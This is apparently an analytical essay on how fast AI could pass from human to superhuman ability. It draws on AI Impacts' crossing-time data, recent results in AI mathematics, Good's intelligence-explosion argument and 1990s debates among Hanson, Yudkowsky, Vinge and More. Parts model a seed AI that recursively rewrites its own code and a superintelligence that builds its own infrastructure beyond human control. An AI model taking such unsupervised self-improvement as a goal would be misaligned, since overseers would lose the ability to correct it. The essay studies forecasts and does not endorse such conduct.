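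The claim that a large gap separates chimpanzees from people is easy to defend for some abilities. A commenter called bob unwin9 noted that Einstein and the village idiot both learned the grammar of their first language without lessons and both understood other people's beliefs and desires. Einstein and the village idiot do not share an ability in physics, but they would score about the same on a test of these everyday abilities, and a chimpanzee would score far lower.

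The last step has the least support. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares people's brains with runners' bodies, which have nearly identical designs even though the best runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Harmful mutations may be part of the explanation. New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them slowly, so everyone carries some, and some people carry more than others. If this is why people differ in ability, less able brains have the same design as other brains but more faults. Breaking a random part makes most machines worse, but this does not mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part will improve it. AI Impacts uses brain-dead people as an extreme example, since their brains often have nearly the same architecture as anyone else's, yet nobody would conclude that an AI at their level was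 almost finished.

This reasoning shows only that human variation is poor evidence for or against the last step, because people would differ about this much whether or not a human-level mind was easy to improve.

### Distance on the scale

Yudkowsky's diagram has no units, so nobody can check whether the dots are in the right places. If intelligence is not one quantity, correct positions may not exist. Even someone who accepts a single scale has to choose what it measures, and that choice largely determines how wide the human range is.

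Brain sizes show how the apparent width of the human range depends on the scale used. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander cited a sample of 46 men whose brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees' brains range from 275 to 500. In cubic centimetres, the human range is nearly as wide as the gap between the largest chimpanzee brain and the smallest human brain, but on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios, it is only about half as wide.

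| Measure | Between people | Between people and chimpanzees | Human range as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of DNA that differ | about 0.1% | about 1.2% | about 8% |
| Brain volume, by subtraction | 450 cm³ | 550 cm³ | 82% |
| Brain volume, by ratio | 1.43 times | 2.1 times | 48% |
| Score in a university mathematics contest | 0 to 100 | 0 | No gap to compare |

The contest in the last row is the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. AI Impacts noted that in one year a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100. A chimpanzee would also score zero, so even among people who chose to enter, nearly all the distance from chimpanzee to Einstein on this measure lies within the human range.

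DNA and brain size are valid measures of what a mind is made of, and the Putnam score is one of what it can do. AI Impacts similarly distinguished performance from development effort, which is how hard it is to build a machine that reaches a given level. Development effort is the relevant measure for takeoff. It has no unit, but researchers can at least count the years engineers needed to get from one level to another.

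### How long machines took to cross

In October 2020, Katja Grace and Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts looked for the year a machine first performed each task at all, the year it matched a human beginner, and the year it matched or passed the best people.

| Task | First attempt to beginner | Beginner to best human | Dates of the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | 1957 to 2006 |
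| Draughts | about 4 years, under 10 at most | about 38 years | about 1956 to 1994 |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years | before 1987 to 2017 |
| Recognising images | over 14 years | 3 years | 2012 to 2015 |

If the village idiot and Einstein were close together on these tasks, machines would have taken a long time to reach beginner level and then quickly passed the champions. This happened in image recognition, but in the board games machines took a long time to get from beginner to champion. Progress was apparently also slow in the video game StarCraft, where machines took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level, according to AI Impacts (2020).

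The chess figure has the best data. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), Grace took an Elo rating of 800 as beginner level and found that the first complete chess program, from 1957, apparently played at about that level. She ended the period in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the highest human rating ever (2,882). She chose this over Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. Ending there would shorten the crossing to forty years. Theestimate is weakest at the start, because the rating of 800 comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source.

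By the Elo formula, a beginner rated 800 has an expected score of about 1 in 160,000 against a player rated 2,882. The human range in chess is therefore very wide. It also starts at the bottom of the scale, because a program that plays legal moves with even slight skill is already as good as some people. *Superhuman isn't well specified* rates the best current programs at about 3,700, some 800 points above the best human, compared with about 2,100 points for the whole human range.

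Early Go programs did not enter tournaments, so Grace could say only that programs had passed beginners by 1987 in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). She dated the end of the crossing to 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The draughts dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) are even rougher. The program Chinook became champion in 1994 after six draws with Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew with pancreatic cancer, so Chinook had shown only that it was about as good as the best player.

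The fast case is image classification. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), Korzekwa took beginner level from five people who tried the task. They had five guesses per picture, and their median error rate was 19 per cent. The expert was one annotator who had practised on a few hundred pictures and still had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. The best program had an error rate of 15.3 per cent in 2012, and in 2015 a program reached 4.5 per cent. This is a different kind of human range, because nobody trains for years to become a champion at sorting photographs. If people did, the top of the range would probably be higher and machines would have needed longer to reach it.

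### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two

Alexander once found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing and used Go to support it. As far as the public knew in September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Grace's longer records changed Alexander's mind about the data, because they showed that AlphaGo's big jump came after decades of gradual improvement. He then tried to explain how the data could be right when the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seemed so much larger than the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein.

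He thought the mutation argument explained why people differ, but not why their differences should be large compared with the gap between people and mice.

Alexander next suggested that brains are not built for chess. He imagined a girl with a powerful gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework and builds one out of Minecraft blocks, which manages only a couple of operations per second however powerful the computer is. Perhaps most people play chess in the same roundabout way, while a few can use much more of their brains. On this account, how badly someone plays chess is a poor guide to how powerful their brain is. As a counterexample, Alexander offered driving, which uses abilities that evolution did build into people. In 2017, self-driving cars nevertheless seemed to have been stuck for some time between the worst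 human drivers and the best.

He also noted that a machine can score in the human range because its superhuman and subhuman abilities average out. A self-driving car that reacts instantly but handles ice badly may have an overall record like a mediocre driver's. Alexander accepted this but found it odd that the average fell within the human range so often. Part of the reason may be that, as a reader commented on Alexander's essay, people stage contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance.

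The everyday picture could still be right, and the human range could be immense. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some measure, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If engineers take five years to build an AI that matches the chimpanzee and continue at the same four points a year, they will match the village idiot seven and a half years later and Einstein more than thirty-seven years after that.

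Alexander saw that a wide human range could mean either a slow takeoff or a fast one. Evolution took humans far beyond chimpanzees in a few million years, which is quick for evolution. If that gap is very large, then intelligence must be easy to increase once the basic design exists. He compared it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent, but engineers could then make it bigger by adding more hydrogen. A wide range therefore implies that AI will take a long time to cross it only if progress does not speed up on the way, and he said he did not know whether it would.

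### Whether narrow tasks are a fair test

Defenders of Yudkowsky's picture can reply that he was talking about general minds. Deep Blue could not hold a conversation or even play draughts. Its engineers improved its chess with methods that helped with little else, so the decades they needed may not indicate how fast a general mind would improve. AI Impacts conceded part of this. Most of its examples were board games, and it allowed that general intelligence might behave differently.

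*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* offers another defence, which grants that people differ enormously in what they achieve. Einstein was only a bit better than other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, and his brain did not need three times as much training as a physics professor's, but he accomplished much more. So for some designs a small change brings a very large gain, and an AI near Einstein's level might make such a gain quickly.

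This version of the claim is better because, under it, Einstein is close to other people in design but far from them in results. But a small change may still be hard to find. Billions of people have been born with small variations on the human brain, and very few turned out like Einstein. An engineer who can try many designs quickly might find the change in a few weeks, while one who has to train a new system for months to test each idea might need years.

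The complaint about narrow tasks was hard to answer in 2017, when there were no general systems to measure. Since then the same kind of program, a large language model trained on text of every sort, has gone from failing at schoolwork to helping with research. The record is clearest in mathematics, because the problems have known levels of difficulty and other people can check the answers.

### Mathematics from 2021 to 2026

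| Date | What AI could do |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | An OpenAI system solves 55% of a set of school word problems; a small group of children aged 9 to 12 solves 60% |
| March 2023 | OpenAI's GPT-4 solves 92% of the same set |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind systems reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard |
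| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow |
| November 2026 | A mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proves the Riemann hypothesis |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI's model took it under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model achieved this without a "narrow, task-specific methodology". This largely answers the objection about chess programs, though the result is still in only one subject.

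Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on this event. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave an AI less than an 8 per cent chance of a gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16 per cent. Yudkowsky won. Taking their figures as exactly 16 and 8, he earned log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of credit, which doubles his weight relative to Christiano's. Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, had said that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. But he had also said that the bet mostly tested one intuition about theorem-proving and did not bear much on "deep facts about intelligence". That seems right, because expecting faster progress than Christiano did is a weaker claim than expecting AI to cross the human range in a month.

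The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that it was correct.

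No person had proved the Riemann Hypothesis in 167 years, so the proof is past the top of the human range when measured by problems solved. It is less clear how much of the proof to credit to the machine. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites *Quanta Magazine*'s account that it took months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. The same account contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt. These results suggest that AI could by then do a good deal of research-level mathematics with little help, even if the hardest problem needed expert guidance.

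AI took five years and a few weeks to go from the level of a schoolchild to the Riemann hypothesis. That is about sixty times the month Yudkowsky had imagined, far too long to fit his arrow. Crossing the human range took nearly ten times as long in chess, though, and at least six times as long in Go.

Progress in mathematics fits the pattern that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, with a long approach to the human range and a short crossing, though the crossing took years and Yudkowsky had spoken of a month. In 1964 Daniel Bobrow, a student at MIT, wrote a program that solved simple algebra problems in restricted English. Machines took another 57 years to get near a child's score on a varied set of word problems, and 5 more to get from there to the top of the human range. In chess, by contrast, they started at the level of a human beginner and spent 49 years in the human range.

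Yudkowsky has accepted something close to this. In 2025, when someone on X called the chart of the tiny gap completely wrong, he agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He later confirmed that by distance he meant the time AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He added that this had so far taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. Counting from those models would cut the passage in mathematics to about two and a half years. The later start is reasonable for general ability, since a program that got half of a child's word problems right in 2021 was useless for most other work. But the passage in general ability has no clear end yet, because systems that help to prove theorems still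 do worse than ordinary people at some everyday tasks.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders attribute the slower passage to how language models are trained. They argue that a model learns by imitating text that people wrote, which quickly brings it to roughly the level of that text. Because geniuses wrote little of it, getting further takes new techniques. A mind that did not learn by imitation might go straight past. This may be true, but there is little sign of a slowdown in mathematics. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), Wei ranked four tests by how long a top human needs per problem: a tenth of a minute for school word problems, then 1 minute, 10 minutes and about 100 minutes for the Olympiad. If the climb began in October 2021, each of these three tenfold steps took about 15 months. If it began with GPT-4 in March 2023, each took about 9. Sixteen more months at either pace would have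 brought AI to problems that take a top human between 20 and 90 hours. It reached the Riemann hypothesis instead, although months of work with an expert are not the same test as an exam.

Years are an awkward unit for the width of the range in any case, because a crossing time depends on speed as well as distance:

crossing time = width of the range ÷ speed of progress.

Chess programmers had small budgets and waited for computers to improve. The 1957 program ran on a machine that carried out about 40,000 instructions per second, and the personal computers of 2006 managed a few billion, roughly 100,000 times as many. AI companies bought more computing power instead of waiting. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, or 1,000- to 3,000-fold over five years. The comparison is loose, because running a chess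 program is different from training a language model. But measured by computing power, the human range was about five powers of ten wide in chess and a little over three in mathematics, a much smaller difference than the one between 49 years and 5.

People also did most of the work of improving these systems during every recorded crossing, though AI was doing a growing share by 2026. AI Impacts noted that a self-improving machine might cross the same range much faster, but that the width of the range relative to the space below it would be just as informative. A forecaster who expects such a machine cannot simply reuse the five-year figure from mathematics and needs to estimate how much faster the work would go.

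## Why smarter designers were expected to cause runaway growth

I. J. Good expected machines to take over improving machines and to do it much faster than people. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Six years later he turned this into the deductive argument behind most forecasts of a hard takeoff. The argument gives a reason to think improvement can continue past human level, but the speed of improvement depends on how much harder each step is than the one before, which Good did not estimate. In 1998 Hanson, More, Yudkowsky and Vinge argued about that speed with very little data.

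### Good's deduction and what it leaves out

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how the explosion might start. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than any science ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

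In 1965, I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that is better than everyone at all such activities can design better machines than people can. He left the next step unstated: people designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones.

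This gives a sequence of better and better machines, but not the size of the improvements or the time between them. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 points better on some scale, and each later improvement is half as large as the last. The machines improve forever, but their total gain never reaches 20 points. If each design also takes twice as long as the one before, people might hardly notice the later improvements. Good needed a further premise about the size of the gains to get an explosion. Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers's version, the "proportionality thesis", in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. It holds that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

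In 1962, Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If it did, he thought, the main hope of an explosion would come from specially bred human geniuses, who might even find a way to remove the ceiling. But he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. One of the book's editors added that even a very good artificial intelligence might take a very long time to make progress on some scientific problems. The editor's example, psychical research, is a poor one, but the point about difficulty is sound.

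Chess is a better example. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially, but the ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years. On this evidence, a designer who improves exponentially might produce only steady gains. But that conclusion depends on using Elo to measure chess ability. Every 400 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning.

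### Faster simulation

Vinge argued that improvements should come faster and faster. People outpace natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads, and he expected fast computers to outpace people by testing ideas faster still. He saw no reason why the resulting progress should not include creating even more intelligent entities, "on a still-shorter time scale".

When Bostrom questioned how Vinge's claims fitted together, Vinge said he expected extremely fast development mostly by analogy with past progress. The analogy supports the idea that a new way of solving problems can be much faster than an old one. It gives less support to the idea of an unbroken series of such accelerations, because the change from natural selection to human thought happened only once. Simulation also helps only if the person building it already knows the relevant rules. An engineer can simulate a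 chip before anyone makes it, but nobody in 1993 knew how to simulate a mind better than their own.

Hanson read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years ending about a century before he wrote, although human brains had not become faster. He also argued that computers had since become enormously faster without making progress much quicker. Even if the claim were true, he added, Vinge would have to say how much progress speeds up for a given increase in processor speed.

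Hal Finney replied that many things affect growth, and that computers might still be too weak to matter. He argued that if their total power kept growing, they would supply most of the combined power of people and machines within a few decades, and problem-solving might then improve as fast as computing power. Hanson answered that even if this were true, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. That growth would still be about ten times as fast as the world economy's in the 1990s. Finney's reply greatly weakens Hanson's second objection, since past computers had not done the reasoning themselves. But neither Finney nor Vinge could supply the figure Hanson had asked for.

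### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky put figures on the feedback loop in a four-sentence version of his argument, which members of the Extropians list discussed in November 1996. He said that computer power doubles every two years, and then that it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. He concluded that computer power goes to infinity four years after the computers doing the research reach human equivalence, and he believed the mathematical name for this was a "singularity".

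In this scenario, the researchers are programs that run on the computers they design. They take two years to double the speed of their hardware. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes two subjective years but only one calendar year, and the one after that takes six months.

| Doubling | Researchers' speed while they work on it | Time it takes | Years elapsed when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
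| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 |
| 10th | 512 | 34 hours | 3.996 |

The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 / (1 − 1/2) = 4 years.

After twenty doublings, the researchers work about a million times as fast as they did at the start, and the infinitely many remaining doublings take two minutes in total.

The prediction of infinite speed assumes that every doubling needs the same two subjective years of thought. If each doubling instead needs r times as much thought as the one before, the researchers reach infinite speed after 4/(2 − r) years, for any r below 2. That is 8 years if r is 1.5 and 40 years if r is 1.9. If r is 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and the speed never becomes infinite.

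Yudkowsky also assumed that research consists only of thinking. If a factory needed three months to make each new generation of chips, however fast the designers thought, the doublings would take 27 months, 15 months, 9 months and so on, always more than three. The computers would still improve extremely fast, but the growth would be exponential and never reach infinity.

Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, denied the first sentence. He thought hardware progress had already entered a "saturation zone", since memory was hardly getting faster. He was wrong about total computing power, which kept doubling for decades, but closer to right about the speed of a single processor. By 2013 Yudkowsky noted that the trend toward faster single processors had almost completely broken down. The speed of one long chain of thought depends more on how fast each processor is than on how many there are.

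In a post of 18 September 1998, Hanson discussed a longer version of the argument from *Staring into the Singularity*, in which computers reach human equivalence around 2035. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he thought Yudkowsky might mean either of two things. If the doubling time depends on all the thinking done by humans and computers, it should have fallen as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 without any matching change. If it depends only on the thinking that goes into hardware research, doubling the number of researchers next year should halve the doubling time, and Hanson didn't expect that either.

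These objections show that adding researchers does not speed up progress proportionally, but Yudkowsky's example involves faster researchers. Some discoveries have to come after others, so a second team working alongside the first may add little, while one team thinking at double speed gets through the whole sequence in half the time. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2013, citing the software industry's saying that nine women can't make a baby in one month. Hanson's figures therefore don't refute the example, but they suggest that the doublings were getting harder, because the chip industry had more engineers and better computers every year and still took about as long as before to double the speed of its chips.

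Sullivan pointed out that part of the loop already existed, since engineers used each generation of chips to lay out and test the next. He expected the process to stay exponential and saw no reason for it to become explosive. Yudkowsky later examined this case in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post that asked how much faster Intel's engineers would work if given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. He concluded that faster computers alone would barely change the pace. That conclusion fits his example, because the engineers' brains would still run at the old speed.

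Yudkowsky replied to Hanson the same day that he had meant the passage as an introduction to positive feedback, and that "Recursive Moore's Law" was not a plausible scenario. He wrote that nobody could justify continuing the doublings forever or assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He called the passage a least-case argument because it left out nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom), quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He meant it to show only that once technology can improve intelligence, past human progress is no longer a guide to the speed of future progress.

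That is a reasonable use of the example, but it doesn't support the speeds he predicted. He thought he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, given as much computing power as a brain and a project the size of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. That second estimate depended on nanotechnology, which he admitted he understood only as an amateur, and he relied on the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler. He wrote that he believed the Singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it".

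Yudkowsky had predicted a very fast rise from about five times human intelligence to billions of times. Hanson replied that "X times human power" had no clear meaning, since machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He wanted a claim he could check, so he suggested measuring intelligence by the income a thinker could earn and asked Yudkowsky to make "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" more precise. Yudkowsky had already said that he neither knew nor cared about world economic growth. In his earlier post asking for a specific model, he had listed the behaviour of a self-improving AI, the future of computer hardware and the reaction of human society among the factual questions to settle.

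### A general growth equation

These cases can all be written as one equation. If I is intelligence on some scale, t is time, and c and p are constants, then

dI/dt = c·Iᵖ.

The left side is the rate at which intelligence grows. The exponent p describes how this rate changes as intelligence increases, accounting for both better designers and harder problems.

- **p below 1:** intelligence keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. At p = 0 growth is a straight line.
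- **p equal to 1:** the percentage growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential.
- **p above 1:** the percentage growth rate rises as intelligence does, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

If intelligence starts at I₀ and p is above 1, that date is

t = 1 / ((p − 1)·c·I₀ᵖ⁻¹).

Yudkowsky's example has p = 2, because a mind twice as fast also improves at twice the percentage rate. If I₀ = 1 and c = 1/4 per year, I doubles in exactly two years, then in one year, then in six months, and reaches infinity four years after the start.

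The table compares three values of p. In each case intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows at 25 per cent a year.

| Years | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 40 |
| 20 | 12 | 148 | Infinite at year 4 |

After two years, an observer could hardly tell slowing growth from exponential growth. Even explosive growth is only about a quarter ahead, so the observer might not be able to tell from the early record of a takeoff which kind it was.

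No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation that gives an infinite result must stop applying at some earlier point, when growth reaches a limit that the equation leaves out. If that limit is far above human level, the growth before it could still be a hard takeoff.

The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, as with the chess ratings. Forecasters who disagree about whether intelligence will grow exponentially may therefore disagree only about which scale to use. Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove a blow-up at a finite date, because if I reaches infinity in year 4, so does its logarithm.

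### The engineer who becomes 1 per cent smarter

Hanson's comment on Vinge gives a clearer example of the same feedback, in which an engineer works on redesigning itself to be 1 per cent smarter. Hanson wrote that people who expect an explosion assume that intelligence multiplies productivity and that each further 1 per cent is equally hard to gain. Under those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time.

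Let the first improvement take a time T. The engineer then works 1.01 times as fast, so the next takes T/1.01, the one after it T/1.01², and so on. The sum is

T + T/1.01 + T/1.01² + … = T / (1 − 1/1.01) = 101T.

If the first improvement takes a month, the engineer reaches infinity in 101 months, or a little under eight and a half years.

Now suppose each improvement is 1 per cent harder than the last. The added difficulty cancels the added speed, so every improvement takes a month, and the engineer's intelligence grows exponentially, doubling about every 70 months. If each improvement is 2 per cent harder than the last, each takes about 1 per cent longer (a factor of 1.02/1.01), and growth is slower than exponential and nearly linear. In the equation above, the three cases correspond to p = 2, p = 1 and p ≈ 0.

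| Difficulty of each improvement | Twice as smart | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 4.2 years | 7.6 years | 8.4 years |
| 1% harder than the last | 5.8 years | 19 years | 58 years |
| 2% harder than the last | 8.3 years | 74 years | 7,900 years |

All three engineers start with the same ability and do the same work in the first month. Good's deduction is consistent with all three cases, since each engineer can always design something better than itself.

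Hanson expected the tasks to get harder, because designers make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers "smarter", as Hanson put it, without accelerating Moore's law.

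None of these closely matches the engineer. People with higher IQ scores did not redesign their brains, and a student who learns more does not write a better curriculum for the following week. Moore's law is the closest, since chips help people design chips. It suggests that the difficulty of improving chips rose roughly as fast as the designers' abilities. But it concerns only one technology, and the difficulty of improving a mind could rise faster or slower.

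### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky tried to describe the feedback inside a single program in *Singularity Analysis*. He was thinking of a seed AI, his term for a program that may be less able than a person but whose makers have built it to improve its own design. He used three quantities:

- **Power** is the raw computing available to the AI. In the short term it is fixed, or has a maximum.
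- **Efficiency** is how much intelligence the AI's code gets from a given amount of power.
- **Intelligence** depends on power and efficiency, and a more intelligent AI is better at improving its own code.

An increase in intelligence lets the AI make its code more efficient, and the more efficient code increases its intelligence again. Suppose that each gain leads to a further gain m times as large. For m below 1, an initial gain of one point grows to

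1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

If m is 0.5, an initial gain of one point grows toward a total of two. If m is 0.9, the total approaches ten. If m is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky described the same threshold without using the letter m. He said an AI has "bottlenecked" when extra intelligence hardly improves efficiency. It reaches what he called the Transcend Point when each gain leads to another that is at least as large, or still large enough to keep the reaction going. At the later Singularity Point, the AI can also increase its power by designing better computers or the machines that make them. The model allows m to change, so an AI could pass one bottleneck and stop at another.

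Yudkowsky guessed that the main bottleneck would be architecture, the program's overall design. An AI that does not understand its own architecture can only speed up the parts it already has. His precedent was EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules of thumb but could not program itself to work in new domains. An AI that understood its architecture could write new abilities or design a better AI, and Yudkowsky expected it to "go all the way". He had little confidence in his claim that architecture would be the last bottleneck.

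In this model, worse initial software can lead to a faster takeoff because improving it frees more computing power. Suppose the first seed AI is so wasteful that it needs a hundred times the computing power of a brain. Once it has made its code as efficient as a brain, it needs only 1 per cent of that power to match its old intelligence and can use the other 99 per cent to become smarter. If its programmers instead write code so good that it reaches human level on a tenth of a brain's power, it may have neither spare computing power nor any obvious way to improve. Yudkowsky thought such an AI might stay at human level for years, though for no more than about ten.

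Overall, Yudkowsky expected a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards" that would begin below human level and pass it quickly. His model does not establish this, because its curves can be chosen to fit any history of growth, and he had no measurements of them. But the model shows why takeoff speed need not be constant, and it separates improvements that an AI can make immediately from those that require new hardware.

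### Whether human-level AI would keep improving

In his comment on Vinge, Max More agreed that people would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly become superintelligent. He observed that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it. A fast AI, he argued, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and its imagination would be as limited as a person's. A community of people could match its speed by dividing up the work. He thought that large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

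Yudkowsky called this the best objection in the discussion. He replied that an AI with every human ability would be far above human level, because it would combine those abilities with a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined Kasparov joined to Deep Blue. When Kasparov wondered how to get his queen to a certain square, the computer would check a million moves in a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI might have a "codic cortex" that perceived computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives shapes. People write programs without one, which he compared to learning geometry without a visual cortex.

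He also had an answer to More's point that people have not made themselves smarter. The genes and processes that wire the brain are not intelligent in the human way, and people cannot rewrite them by thinking. Human experience is therefore weak evidence about a mind that can edit its own code, but this does not show that such editing would be easy. A person who could rearrange their own neurons might not know which ones to move, and Yudkowsky suspected that he would cripple himself before getting far if he tried.

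More made a stronger point about numbers. He expected a few very fast human-level minds to make little difference, but thought millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", though no sudden break with the past. An AI's makers can run only a few copies if each needs a large share of the world's computers, but they can soon have millions if each runs on one cheap machine. The codic cortex would help with the programming in either case, but the number of copies would largely determine how many ideas the AIs could test at once.

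### Whether the world would keep up

More also doubted that a superintelligence would change the world quickly, even if it arrived overnight, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before they reorganised enough to become visibly more productive.

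Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, made a similar case with an economic model. Production needs many things, including land, energy, skilled people and regulatory approval, and whichever improves most slowly limits the rest. Even free electricity generation would have only a minor effect at first because, by his account, consumers pay mostly for transporting the electricity. For the whole economy to grow explosively, a technology has to raise the return on the *worst* investment people still make, so it has to improve almost everything.

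With Hanson's standard value for people's attitude to risk, the return on that worst investment is

A = (d − n) / (i − s).

Here d is the rate at which people discount the future (3 per cent a year), n is population growth (1.4 per cent), i is the share of an investment's return that the investor keeps, and s is the share of capital used to make more capital. Hanson assumed that i was 50 per cent and estimated s at 34 per cent for 1995, which gives a return of 10 per cent. Consumption per person then grows by 2 per cent a year. If s rose to 49 per cent, the return would have to be 160 per cent, and consumption per person would grow by about 77 per cent a year. The model therefore allows explosive growth, but only if there are enough extremely profitable investments. Hanson thought the accumulation of all new technologies might bring this about in roughly a century and a half.

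The model is based on the assumptions that investors keep the preferences evolution gave them and that the economy absorbs each technology through ordinary investment. A superintelligence that could build its own factories might not depend on either. Allowing for this, More wrote that physical changes would take time "unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics appear before the superintelligence". Yudkowsky expected the superintelligence to develop nanotechnology itself, and Vinge told the novelist Gregory Benford that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long a superintelligence would need human factories and permission. None of them had evidence about this beyond Drexler's theoretical work.

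Hanson told the list that proponents of a singularity had neither made clear what it was nor offered a coherent argument for it. But he had his own argument for one, based on the world economy's past jumps to faster growth with farming and then industry. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) wrote that he was "basically" predicting a singularity within the next century.

### Vinge's ranking and Yudkowsky's withdrawal

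Vinge answered More's doubt about speed by referring back to his argument from faster simulation. He gave his own odds in the post of 16 September, in this order:

1. A very hard takeoff from "fine-grained" distributed systems, in which many small processes work together across a network.
2. No singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.
3. Two scenarios tied in likelihood: people becoming superhuman by working closely with computers, and humanity and its machines forming a single superorganism.

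Vinge expected the superorganism to develop gently. He thought that human-computer teams might also develop slowly, but that their progress could become explosive once they succeeded. He therefore rated both a very hard takeoff and no takeoff as more likely than a gentle one. This makes some sense if the main obstacle is software complexity, because people would either overcome it, after which the machines would improve quickly, or remain stuck. But he gave no probabilities, and he based his ranking on judgement rather than a model.

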